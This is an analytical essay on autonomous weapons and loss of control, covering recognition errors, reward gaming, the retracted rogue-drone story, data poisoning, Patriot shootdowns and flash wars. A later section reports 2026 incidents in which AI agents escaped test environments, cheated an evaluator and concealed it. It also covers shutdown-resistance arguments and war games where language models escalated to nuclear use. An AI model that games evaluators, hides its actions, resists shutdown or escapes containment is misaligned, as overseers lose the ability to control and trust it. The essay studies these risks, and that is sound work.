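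The sceptics are probably right about a general ban on autonomous targeting, at least for states that expect to fight Russia soon, and right that the main producers would not join it. Their case is much weaker against a narrow ban on weapons that alter their own targets, because states would gain little by cheating, armies could lawfully retrain weapons at the base instead, and no army yet has such weapons to give up. China's delegates could support such a ban if they relaxed their insistence on the other four traits. The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write the rule. If an army fields a weapon of this kind before the rule is written, and it works, the comparison with blinding lasers will no longer hold.

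## How a learning weapon could act outside its operators' control

An army has its own reasons to avoid weapons that change their targets, since the new target might be one of its own vehicles. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes two ways for operators to keep control: they can predict what a weapon will do before switching it on, and they can stop it if it goes wrong. If a weapon makes *r* attacks a minute, carries *m* munitions, and its operator needs *t* minutes to stop it, the number of wrong attacks is at most

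$$N = \min(m,\; r \times t)$$

A launcher with 20 missiles that fires 12 times a minute can make six wrong attacks if the crew takes half a minute to stop it, and 20 if the crew can't stop it. A hundred soldiers seldom make the same mistake at the same time, but Scharre points out that identical weapons are likely to share the same software flaw. A hundred launchers could therefore make 2,000 wrong attacks if their crews couldn't stop them.

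Operators could lose control of a weapon in at least six ways. Only one requires the weapon to learn in the field, and another has led to aircrew deaths with no machine learning involved.

### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar conditions

A recognition model usually gives a raw score, *z*, to each class of object it has learned. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

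$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a drone uses a model that has learned to recognise only tanks, lorries and buses, and it flies over a greenhouse. If the model scores the greenhouse 4 as a tank, 1 as a lorry and 0 as a bus, the probability of a tank is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94 per cent. This means only that the greenhouse looks more like a tank than like a lorry or a bus. The formula does not include "none of these" as an option, so a drone set to attack anything with a tank probability above 90 per cent would attack the greenhouse.

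Major General Daniel Simpson described a confident mistake of this sort in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. In a US Air Force test, an experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

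Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the loss of accuracy more systematically, using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network identified 96.8 per cent of the vehicles correctly in the kinds of scene it had trained on, but only 22.8 per cent in new ones. Accuracy also depended on the radar's downward angle, averaging 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya did not measure confidence, so these figures do not show whether a model gives any warning when it is wrong.

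Another of Shaya's results is more worrying for a weapon. When most vehicle types had training images from the test angle and a few did not, the network recognised only 9 per cent of the vehicles that lacked them, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had such images. It mostly mistook these vehicles for types it had been trained on from that angle. An army may well have thousands of pictures of enemy tanks from above and hardly any of the local ambulances, so its weapon could mistake an ambulance for a tank.

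Maven, the Pentagon system that suggests targets, had a similar problem in real use. Its image recognition had trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Its users could see that it wasn't working, and nobody was relying on it to fire at anything.

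A weapon that passes its tests can still perform badly in other conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes trials in temperate Europe may make it perform worse elsewhere, even in climates its training data covered.

Hand-written software can also fail in conditions that nobody tested. Scharre recalls that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The pilots knew at once that something was wrong, but when a recognition model mistakes a greenhouse for a tank, its output looks the same as when it is correct.

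One remedy is to let the software report uncertainty. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes a classifier that can assign belief to a group of possibilities as well as to a single one. If it can't tell a bomber from an airliner, it should report that the aircraft may be either until it has more evidence. This clearly helps with types known to look alike. It would help less with an object the designers hadn't thought of, such as a greenhouse, because they couldn't have included it in any group.

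### Meeting the measured goal in the wrong way

Training improves a model's score, which is only a stand-in for what the designers want. If the model can score well without doing what they want, it will often learn to do that instead.

Shaya showed that a network can identify a vehicle even when the vehicle has been removed from the image. The test used MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Networks now identify the vehicle in about 99 per cent of the images. Shaya erased the central part of every image, including the whole vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could do this because the ground around each vehicle looked similar in the training and test images.

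That result shows that the shortcut was available, but not that an ordinary network would take it. The newer collection of civilian vehicles provides better evidence of that. On unfamiliar scenes, a network trained only on the vehicles was right 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for one trained on the whole image. The second network had evidently learned something from the background that made it less accurate on new scenes. A larger model, already trained on about 180,000 radar images, got even more information from the background than the ordinary network did. The two had the same score on complete MSTAR images, so an army that checked only this standard score would not have noticed the problem.

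Systems that learn actions by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, can produce stranger results. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) considered such systems, as they were then, particularly unpredictable and hard to control, and unsuited to complex real-world use.

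The boat was in a game, and no public report describes a fielded weapon behaving this way. Most learned targeting software only recognises objects, labelling them "tank" or "lorry", so it can't invent a tactic. Shortcuts like the one in the radar images are a more immediate danger for weapons now in use.

### The "rogue drone" that never flew

The best-known story about a military AI pursuing the wrong goal is false. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. He said that the drone killed its operator for forbidding some attacks, and that after trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

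News of a drone turning on its operator spread quickly, and on 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a correction from Hamilton. He said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation took place, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was*. The article raised the possibility that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida, but Hamilton would have known, and he denied it himself. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated the claim false.

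Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it attacks, and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, and one that kills the operator and attacks all ten sites earns 100. If the drone loses 50 points for killing the operator, that total falls to 50 and obeying scores higher. But if there is no penalty for destroying the tower, the drone can still earn 100 by destroying it and attacking all ten sites.

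Killing the operator raises the drone's score only if the drone may attack when nobody answers. If it needs a positive order for each attack, it can't score once the operator is dead. The drone would also need to be able to attack its own side, and to discover in training that doing so raised its score. The War Zone asked why the designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible, for example by fencing off an area. The story is a fair warning about using points to keep a weapon under control, but it isn't evidence that any weapon has turned on its operators.

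### Behaviour that drifts after testing

A weapon that learns in the field can move away from the behaviour its testers approved, even if every update works as designed. *Beyond Deadlock* (Zając, 2022) proposes a moratorium on in-combat learning for this reason. Zając, a philosopher who opposes a general ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that such learning could bring huge rewards in a long war. But he argues that it could introduce behaviour never tested against the laws of war, and he would keep the moratorium until people can understand what a model has learned as it learns it. He concedes that breaches would be hard to detect.

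The danger is greatest when a weapon learns from its own guesses. Suppose a drone treats every vehicle it attacks as a confirmed military target and adds the picture to its examples. At launch, five of every 100 vehicles it attacks are civilian lorries. These lorries then become examples of what to attack, so the model accepts more of them next time. If each round of learning multiplies the error by *k*, then after *n* rounds it is

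$$e_n = e_0 \times k^n$$

With *k* = 1.5, the five lorries become 38 after five rounds. With *k* = 0.8, because correct examples outweigh the bad ones, they fall to fewer than two. These numbers are invented, and real errors would not grow so regularly. But a test before launch measures only $e_0$, and to predict later errors the testers would also need to know *k*, which depends on what the drone encounters in the war.

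Zając's moratorium covers learning by a single weapon and by a whole fleet. When the drones in a fleet share what they learn, one drone's mistake can quickly spread to all the others. Learning separately confines a mistake to one drone, but the commander soon has a fleet of drones that behave differently from one another.

No fielded weapon is known to learn this way, so the case for a moratorium rests on how learning works and how hard it is to test.

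### Deception by the enemy

An enemy has good reason to cause the mistakes that engineers try to avoid. In experiments, slightly altered images have fooled recognition systems. Scharre describes another experiment in which networks labelled images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, where people saw static or wavy lines. However, experimenters can study a system at leisure, and an enemy may not be able to.

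Cruder deception already works in war. Ukrainian forces have sent Russian attack drones off course by broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals. The drones still follow their programs, but in the wrong place. Spoofing these signals doesn't involve machine learning, and it is probably easier than finding a paint pattern that fools an unknown model from every angle.

An enemy could also tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. If someone adds a few thousand mislabelled pictures to the data, the model may learn to ignore one type of tank or to treat a civilian vehicle as military, but otherwise seem to work normally. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries about the lack of proven methods for checking where military data came from, but it cites no case of a weapon with poisoned data.

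An enemy could also use decoys to teach false lessons to drones that learn in the field. If a decoy fools a drone with a frozen model, the attacker may lose that drone, but the next one starts with the same settings. A drone that learns from its attacks may keep the false lesson after the decoy has gone. For instance, the enemy could fit scrap lorries with heaters so that they looked like tanks to an infrared camera, and the fleet might then start attacking ordinary lorries. This would be harder than it sounds, because the enemy would need some idea of how the drones learned and would get little feedback on whether the trick had worked.

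Scharre points out that an opponent who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. A less predictable weapon would be harder to exploit, but its commander would also find it harder to keep its effects within the law, so there is no perfect defence.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

Operators were losing control of weapons long before weapons had computers. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that curved back towards it. Nobody aboard could switch the torpedo off, and it sank the submarine.

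A radio link lets an operator call off a modern drone, but jamming, terrain or distance can break it. Defense One (2015) points out that a software "kill switch" works only while the link holds and the weapon still responds to commands. What the weapon does next depends on what its designers chose. Scharre distinguishes three possibilities:

- *Fail-safe.* The weapon attacks only targets that people approved before the link broke. It may use jamming to defend itself, but not lethal force.
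- *Fail-dangerous.* It attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force against anything that attacks it.
- *Fail-deadly.* It may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

An enemy who jams the link to a fail-deadly weapon turns it from a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one. An army that expects heavy jamming may still choose this design, because a fail-safe drone that has not yet received a target would return with its warhead or crash. The fail-dangerous option allows the kind of self-protection that Türkiye read into paragraph 36(d). It is safer only if the weapon can recognise an attack, since a drone that mistook a flare for a missile could kill the person who fired the flare.

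Some operators choose before launch to give up the communications link that would let them stop a weapon. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna, so nobody could have recalled it after launch even if they had seen civilians at the petrol station.

### Supervisors who trust the machine

Even with a working link, a supervisor may fail to intervene. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists what a supervisor needs: an up-to-date understanding of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American crews of the Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, had the means to intervene but still shot down two friendly aircraft. Engineers had written the Patriot's rules by hand, so machine learning was not involved.

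In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot missile system as an army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot can't fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, but the Patriot worked in much more crowded skies. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step, and the Army came out of the war with great faith in the system.

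In March 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile designed to destroy radars. An electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly performed badly, as it had in many exercises. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator approved the shot. Hawley's account suggests that it was in automatic mode, since he attributes this shootdown and another to the Army's reliance on that setting. The mode may not have mattered much, because the crew had so little time to check the computer's classification.

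Scharre counts three independent failures in the Tornado case: those of the computer, the identification system and the human operator. But the operator made the mistake because the computer had already made it, so those two failures were not really independent.

Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the Patriot couldn't fire unless somebody took a deliberate step. On 2 April radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. The safeguard failed because the officer either didn't know what the order would do or forgot in the rush.

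An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed, because the crews had acted as their training and commanders had taught them. He had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992, but the Army had since shortened training and put less experienced people at the consoles. A general later asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably, and he considers such a system fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained.

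The Patriot hit friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements, but it had far more than 11 chances to do so. With 60 batteries and 41,000 allied flights, batteries could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such detections, an error rate of one in a million would lead to two shootdowns on average. An error that rare would be almost impossible to find in testing.

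People limited the damage. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, and they launched no more Patriots in that campaign. Scharre argues that a version without human supervisors might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. That seems right for the misidentified Tornado, since the same mistake could easily have happened again, but less so for the false missile track, which was a much rarer coincidence.

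More human control would not have prevented every disaster in air defence, and in at least one the crew would have done better to trust their computer. One case study in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack.

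People and software can also correct each other's mistakes if they have time. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an image-search test in which AI alone achieved 44 per cent precision and people alone about 85 per cent. When the AI showed people where to look, they exceeded 95 per cent, and the work took about an hour instead of more than five. An analyst with an hour can look again at a doubtful image, but the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had only seconds.

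### Flash wars

If two armies let their weapons return fire automatically, the weapons may react to each other before any commander understands what has happened. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes.

American regulators first blamed an automatic selling program, which completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. Other programs reacted to its orders and to each other, and prices collapsed. This explanation was soon disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers have pointed to a combination of causes. Most accounts agree that the trading programs at least made the crash worse.

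A simple model shows how the military version might work. Suppose one side fires one shot by mistake, and each side answers every shot with *k* shots of its own. The *n*th reply then contains $k^n$ shots. With *k* = 1.5, the thirteenth reply would contain about 195. Machines that reply every two seconds would reach that point in 26 seconds, while officers who take ten minutes over each reply would need more than two hours, which gives somebody time to telephone. With *k* = 0.8, the exchange dies out at any speed. The escalation therefore comes from a rule that returns more fire than it receives, and speed removes the chance to change that rule.

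A flash war is more plausible in some settings than in others. Trading programs send orders over a cable in a fraction of a second, whereas a drone that needs ten minutes to reach the enemy can't make 13 replies in half a minute. Weapons also run out of ammunition. A flash war is more realistic between missile batteries or armed drones facing each other across a narrow border, especially if they react to a launch without waiting for the impact. The fighting could still end with those weapons, because the governments would then have to decide whether to send in the rest of their forces. States have often chosen not to go to war over an aircraft shot down by mistake.

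War lacks the safeguards that limit the damage from a stock market crash. Trading in the main futures contract paused automatically for five seconds during the 2010 crash, and prices then began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades, whereas nobody can undo an air strike. Regulators have since added more "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast, and more than a thousand of them tripped on one day in August 2015. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre argues that battlefields have no such protection. Nobody has the authority to stop both armies the way an exchange can stop all its traders.

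Each army could still build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, such as the cap on attacks that Norway wanted in the Geneva text. But an army whose weapons pause may go on taking fire, whereas a trader halted by a market's circuit breaker knows that the others have stopped too. Rivals could agree on matching caps in advance, though neither could easily check the other's software. EFF considers the interactions between deployed military systems impossible to model. That may be too strong for simple weapons, but an army can't reliably simulate an enemy program it has never seen.

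No flash war has happened. The nearest historical example is a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Moscow could have used its hotline to ask Washington, but an American denial would have proved little, since a country that had just launched an attack would also deny it.

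### What the safeguards leave

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that engineers know how to contain most of these dangers. Engineers can freeze the model, confine the weapon to a small area for a short time, and make it switch itself off when its task is over or something goes wrong. Armed forces already largely work this way. In 2019 the ICRC found that most existing autonomous weapons protected ships, bases or territory against incoming objects, that humans supervised nearly all of them, and that crews mostly activated their autonomous modes for limited periods.

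The table shows how far each safeguard would help.

| Cause of losing control | Strongest evidence | Frozen model | Small area, short time | Self-deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Military test | Doesn't help | Limits the damage | Helps only if the weapon detects the problem |
| Wrong way of meeting the goal | Laboratory and games | Doesn't help if the fault dates from training | Limits the damage | Little help |
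| Drift after testing | Argument only | Removes it | Less time to drift | Helps if the approved model returns before the next mission |
| Deception by the enemy | False navigation in war, altered images in research | Prevents lasting changes in the field, but not tricks | Fails if the weapon mistakes its position | The enemy may trigger it |
| Lost link | Weapons in war | Doesn't help | Limits the damage | Largely removes it |
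| Supervisors who trust the machine | Patriot shootdowns | Doesn't help | Limits the damage | Little help |

Freezing the model is the only safeguard in the table that removes the drift completely, and it also prevents the weapon from learning something false from a decoy. But a frozen model may become less accurate every week as conditions change, for example if the enemy repaints its tanks, and its operators will then want to retrain it at the base. War on the Rocks contrasts the Pentagon's older AI, which does one fixed task, with general-purpose models, which it describes as constantly changing. In the Anthropic case, at least, the changes came from new versions that the Pentagon could test first, so a general-purpose model can be frozen too.

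Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate reduce the harm from its mistakes without making it more accurate. They reduce that harm less near a town, and they would not prevent a flash war at a border, where a small area and half a minute might be enough.

The CCW's rules on mines already set a precedent for self-deactivation. For some types of mine, no more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An army that laid 10,000 would then have at most ten working mines left. A clock is a good trigger because it doesn't depend on how the weapon interprets its surroundings. A weapon that switches off when conditions seem unfamiliar is less dependable, since a model that classifies a greenhouse with 94 per cent confidence would not detect anything unusual.

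Stopping can do harm as well. The ICRC gives the examples of an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, and a self-driving car that stops on a busy motorway. A drone that shuts down over a city may fall on someone with its warhead still attached. If it shuts down whenever it loses its link, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, the problem that led the army to want autonomy.

Several safeguards are much better than one, but only if they don't fail for the same reason. If each of three safeguards fails once in ten missions, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a thousand missions. But jamming can defeat two safeguards at once, by breaking the link to the supervisor and stopping the weapon from detecting whether it has left its permitted area. If the third safeguard is a recall command, the same jamming will block it too, whereas a clock will still end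 the mission on time.

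## Whether military AI makes losing control of advanced AI more likely

A clock can end a drone's mission because the drone's software has no way to reach the clock. People who worry about losing control of advanced AI have a very different kind of system in mind. It might work out what the clock was for and disable it, or copy itself to another computer before the time ran out. No weapon known to be in use runs on such software, but several writers think military AI makes this kind of loss more likely. Their case rests on four claims:

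1. *Haste.* Military competition pushes states to deploy AI before it is safe.
2. *Force.* Weapons and command links could give physical force to a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intended.
3. *Secrecy.* Classified work keeps failures from researchers who could learn from them.
4. *Habit.* People who let machines decide whom to kill may give up control elsewhere too.

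### What losing control would take

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, sets out three conditions for losing control of advanced AI. The system must be able to undermine control, for example by deceiving its supervisors, carrying out long plans or copying itself to new machines. It must tend to use those abilities. And people must have deployed it where it can do harm. The report found early signs of the abilities, mostly in laboratory tests, but none strong enough to enable a loss of control. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

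A drone's recognition model only labels images, so it does not meet the first condition at all. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has written against both autonomous weapons and the race to build more capable AI. But in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he sees the main danger in systems that combine autonomy with generality and high intelligence. A drone that hunts for tanks is autonomous but neither general nor highly intelligent.

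### The agents that got out in 2026

The February report is already out of date in one respect. It said that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps, using other software.) At that rate, the length would have grown to about 2.7 times its February level by December. Over the same months, some agents escaped from the environments their developers were testing them in.

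The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how, between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents also reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments.

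Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, thinks that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment "all came together in a real system" that summer. But the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does not predict a severe loss of control, and it acknowledges that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

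Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They are right that a better-guarded network might have contained the agents and that the company is responsible for its network. But poor network security does not explain why the agents tried to hide their cheating. Better security would also have to keep working against more capable agents.

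This was still a long way from a permanent loss of control, because people stopped the agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the available evidence as evidence of "specific component capabilities", not of a demonstrated ability to cause full loss of control. The companies have become more cautious. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model in April, and by December the leading laboratories were talking about slowing down or pausing, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026).

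None of these agents was a weapon or was used by an army. The incidents make loss of control more believable in general, but they don't show that military AI contributes to it.

### Haste

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI researchers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The letter concluded that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea" and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It mainly warned that cheap weapons would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, and did not argue that the weapons would lead to AI that nobody could control.

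Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, made that argument about the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In a 2024 essay, he criticised the idea that the United States should try to win it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this one a suicide race because both countries would lose if either built a system that nobody could control.

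Simmons-Edler and colleagues come closest to connecting military AI with haste. They warn that "rapid militarization of foundation models incentivizes premature deployment", especially in classified settings. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. In their account, officials don't know how much AI will matter in war, so they overestimate it for fear of investing too little, and their rivals respond by investing more. Officials may even look for conflicts in which to test the new systems.

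A small example shows why each side might hurry even if both understood the danger. Suppose two rivals can each deploy a system now, with a 10 per cent chance that it escapes control, or test it for six more months and reduce the chance to 4 per cent. An escape from either would harm both. The chance of at least one escape is then

$$1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)$$

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two chances. If both deploy now, it is 19 per cent. If one waits, it falls to 13.6 per cent, and if both wait, to 7.8 per cent. So a state that waits reduces the danger by 5.4 or 5.8 percentage points, depending on what its rival does. If it considers a six-month lead worth 7 points of danger, it will deploy now in either case, although both states would be better off if both waited.

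The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the value assigned to being first. Tegmark would say that being first to build an uncontrollable system is worth nothing. A government that doubts AI can escape human control will hurry, because it will put a high value on being first.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest public case of a government pressing a developer in this way. It is good evidence of pressure but weaker evidence of premature deployment, because the department is not known to have put Claude in an autonomous weapon.

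Armed forces also have strong reasons not to hurry. They value obedience and reliability, and a commander may lose soldiers if a weapon doesn't follow an order, a far worse outcome than the lost customer a company usually faces when its chatbot doesn't follow instructions. Military buyers could therefore push developers towards models that follow instructions and don't resist being stopped, although the history of the Patriot missile shows that armies aren't always this careful.

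Military requirements can also make AI harder to control. An army wants its weapons to keep working when the enemy jams them, sends false orders or tries to capture them. A weapon may have trouble distinguishing a genuine order to stop from an enemy's imitation. Signed commands can solve this for a drone that runs a fixed program. But training a highly capable agent to persist despite interference could make it harder to stop, though no public evidence shows that military training has had this effect.

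A further difficulty for the haste claim is that AI companies already compete fiercely for customers, and would continue to do so even if every army gave up AI. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three of these companies briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026. Bengio told the same meeting that companies admit to catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race", according to his published speech.

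Military rivalry may matter more if the companies do try to slow down, because a government that believes its survival depends on leading in AI could object. Tech Policy Press' *Why fear matters in governing military AI* describes this fear on both sides and argues that treating AI as a race may increase the dangers each wants to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report* also lists "strategic pressures" alongside commercial ones as influences on deployment. Nobody has measured how much each adds. The military share probably comes mostly from competition over general-purpose models, and much less from competition over drones.

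### Force

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) explains why a machine might resist being switched off even if it has no instinct for survival. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off, so if it is capable enough, it has a reason to prevent that. A system with weapons would have more ways to stop people from switching it off.

The *International AI Safety Report* breaks the deployment environment down into criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (what the AI can reach) and permissions (what it may do without approval). A customer-service chatbot scores low on all three. A general-purpose model connected to an army's command network could score high. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several AI systems for command and targeting, including the American product Defense Llama and China's ChatBIT, both of which had reached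 the demonstration stage. A drone's onboard software could stay as simple as it is now and still carry out a misaligned system's orders if they arrived through the normal channel.

Such a takeover would run into practical limits. People have to charge the drones, fit the warheads and carry them to the launch site. A thousand one-way attack drones could kill many people, but each works only once. The system that sent them would still depend on power stations and data centres that people could shut down.

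A more serious objection is that a very capable AI might not need weapons. It could disable power grids, steal money and pay people to act for it. The agents of 2026 broke into other organisations' systems using only computers. An AI able to take over an army's network could probably also do great damage through civilian ones, so removing the drones would not make it safe. Weapons would add most to the danger from an AI that could misuse an official connection to them but could not obtain other means of doing harm. That range of capability may be narrow, and an AI that was improving quickly might soon pass through it.

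Nuclear weapons are different because a single use could be catastrophic. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a binding ban on AI making launch decisions, even under human supervision. They would also ban or tightly constrain AI advice on nuclear strategy. They note that the United States promised in its 2022 defence strategy to keep a human in the loop for any launch but did not mention AI advisers.

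Aguirre's concern about autonomous weapons is more about war than about escaped AI. In the discussion of his post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he says he expects such weapons to increase the number of conflicts and the risk that they escalate. Kyle Bogosian, a soldier who replied to such fears on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to one common version of this argument. He argues that if weapons that spare soldiers' lives are bad because they make war more acceptable, then armies should give up body armour and medics too. His objection doesn't address escalation through speed or error, which could happen even if politicians were no more willing to start a war.

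### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have tested what general-purpose models do when they command a country in a crisis. The best-known early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. Some games started peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often by building up arms, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, which an army would have little reason to choose as an adviser.

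A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

That sensitivity also offers a remedy. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) substantially reduced escalation in an earlier war game by adding two simple, non-technical interventions, and concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security work were premature. Such interventions are useful to an army that wants cautious advice, but the fact that they work suggests that other simple changes might increase escalation.

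Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of these experiments in early 2026. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

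Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times the accident rule pushed it there from a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. One deliberate choice in 42 sides is too few to estimate a rate. Even if the sides were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

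None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and never won against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its games. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained under one set of conditions may be dangerous under another, so testers should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. He acknowledges that he could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines, because they came with different scenarios. Still, a commander would be most likely to ask for quick advice when facing a deadline.

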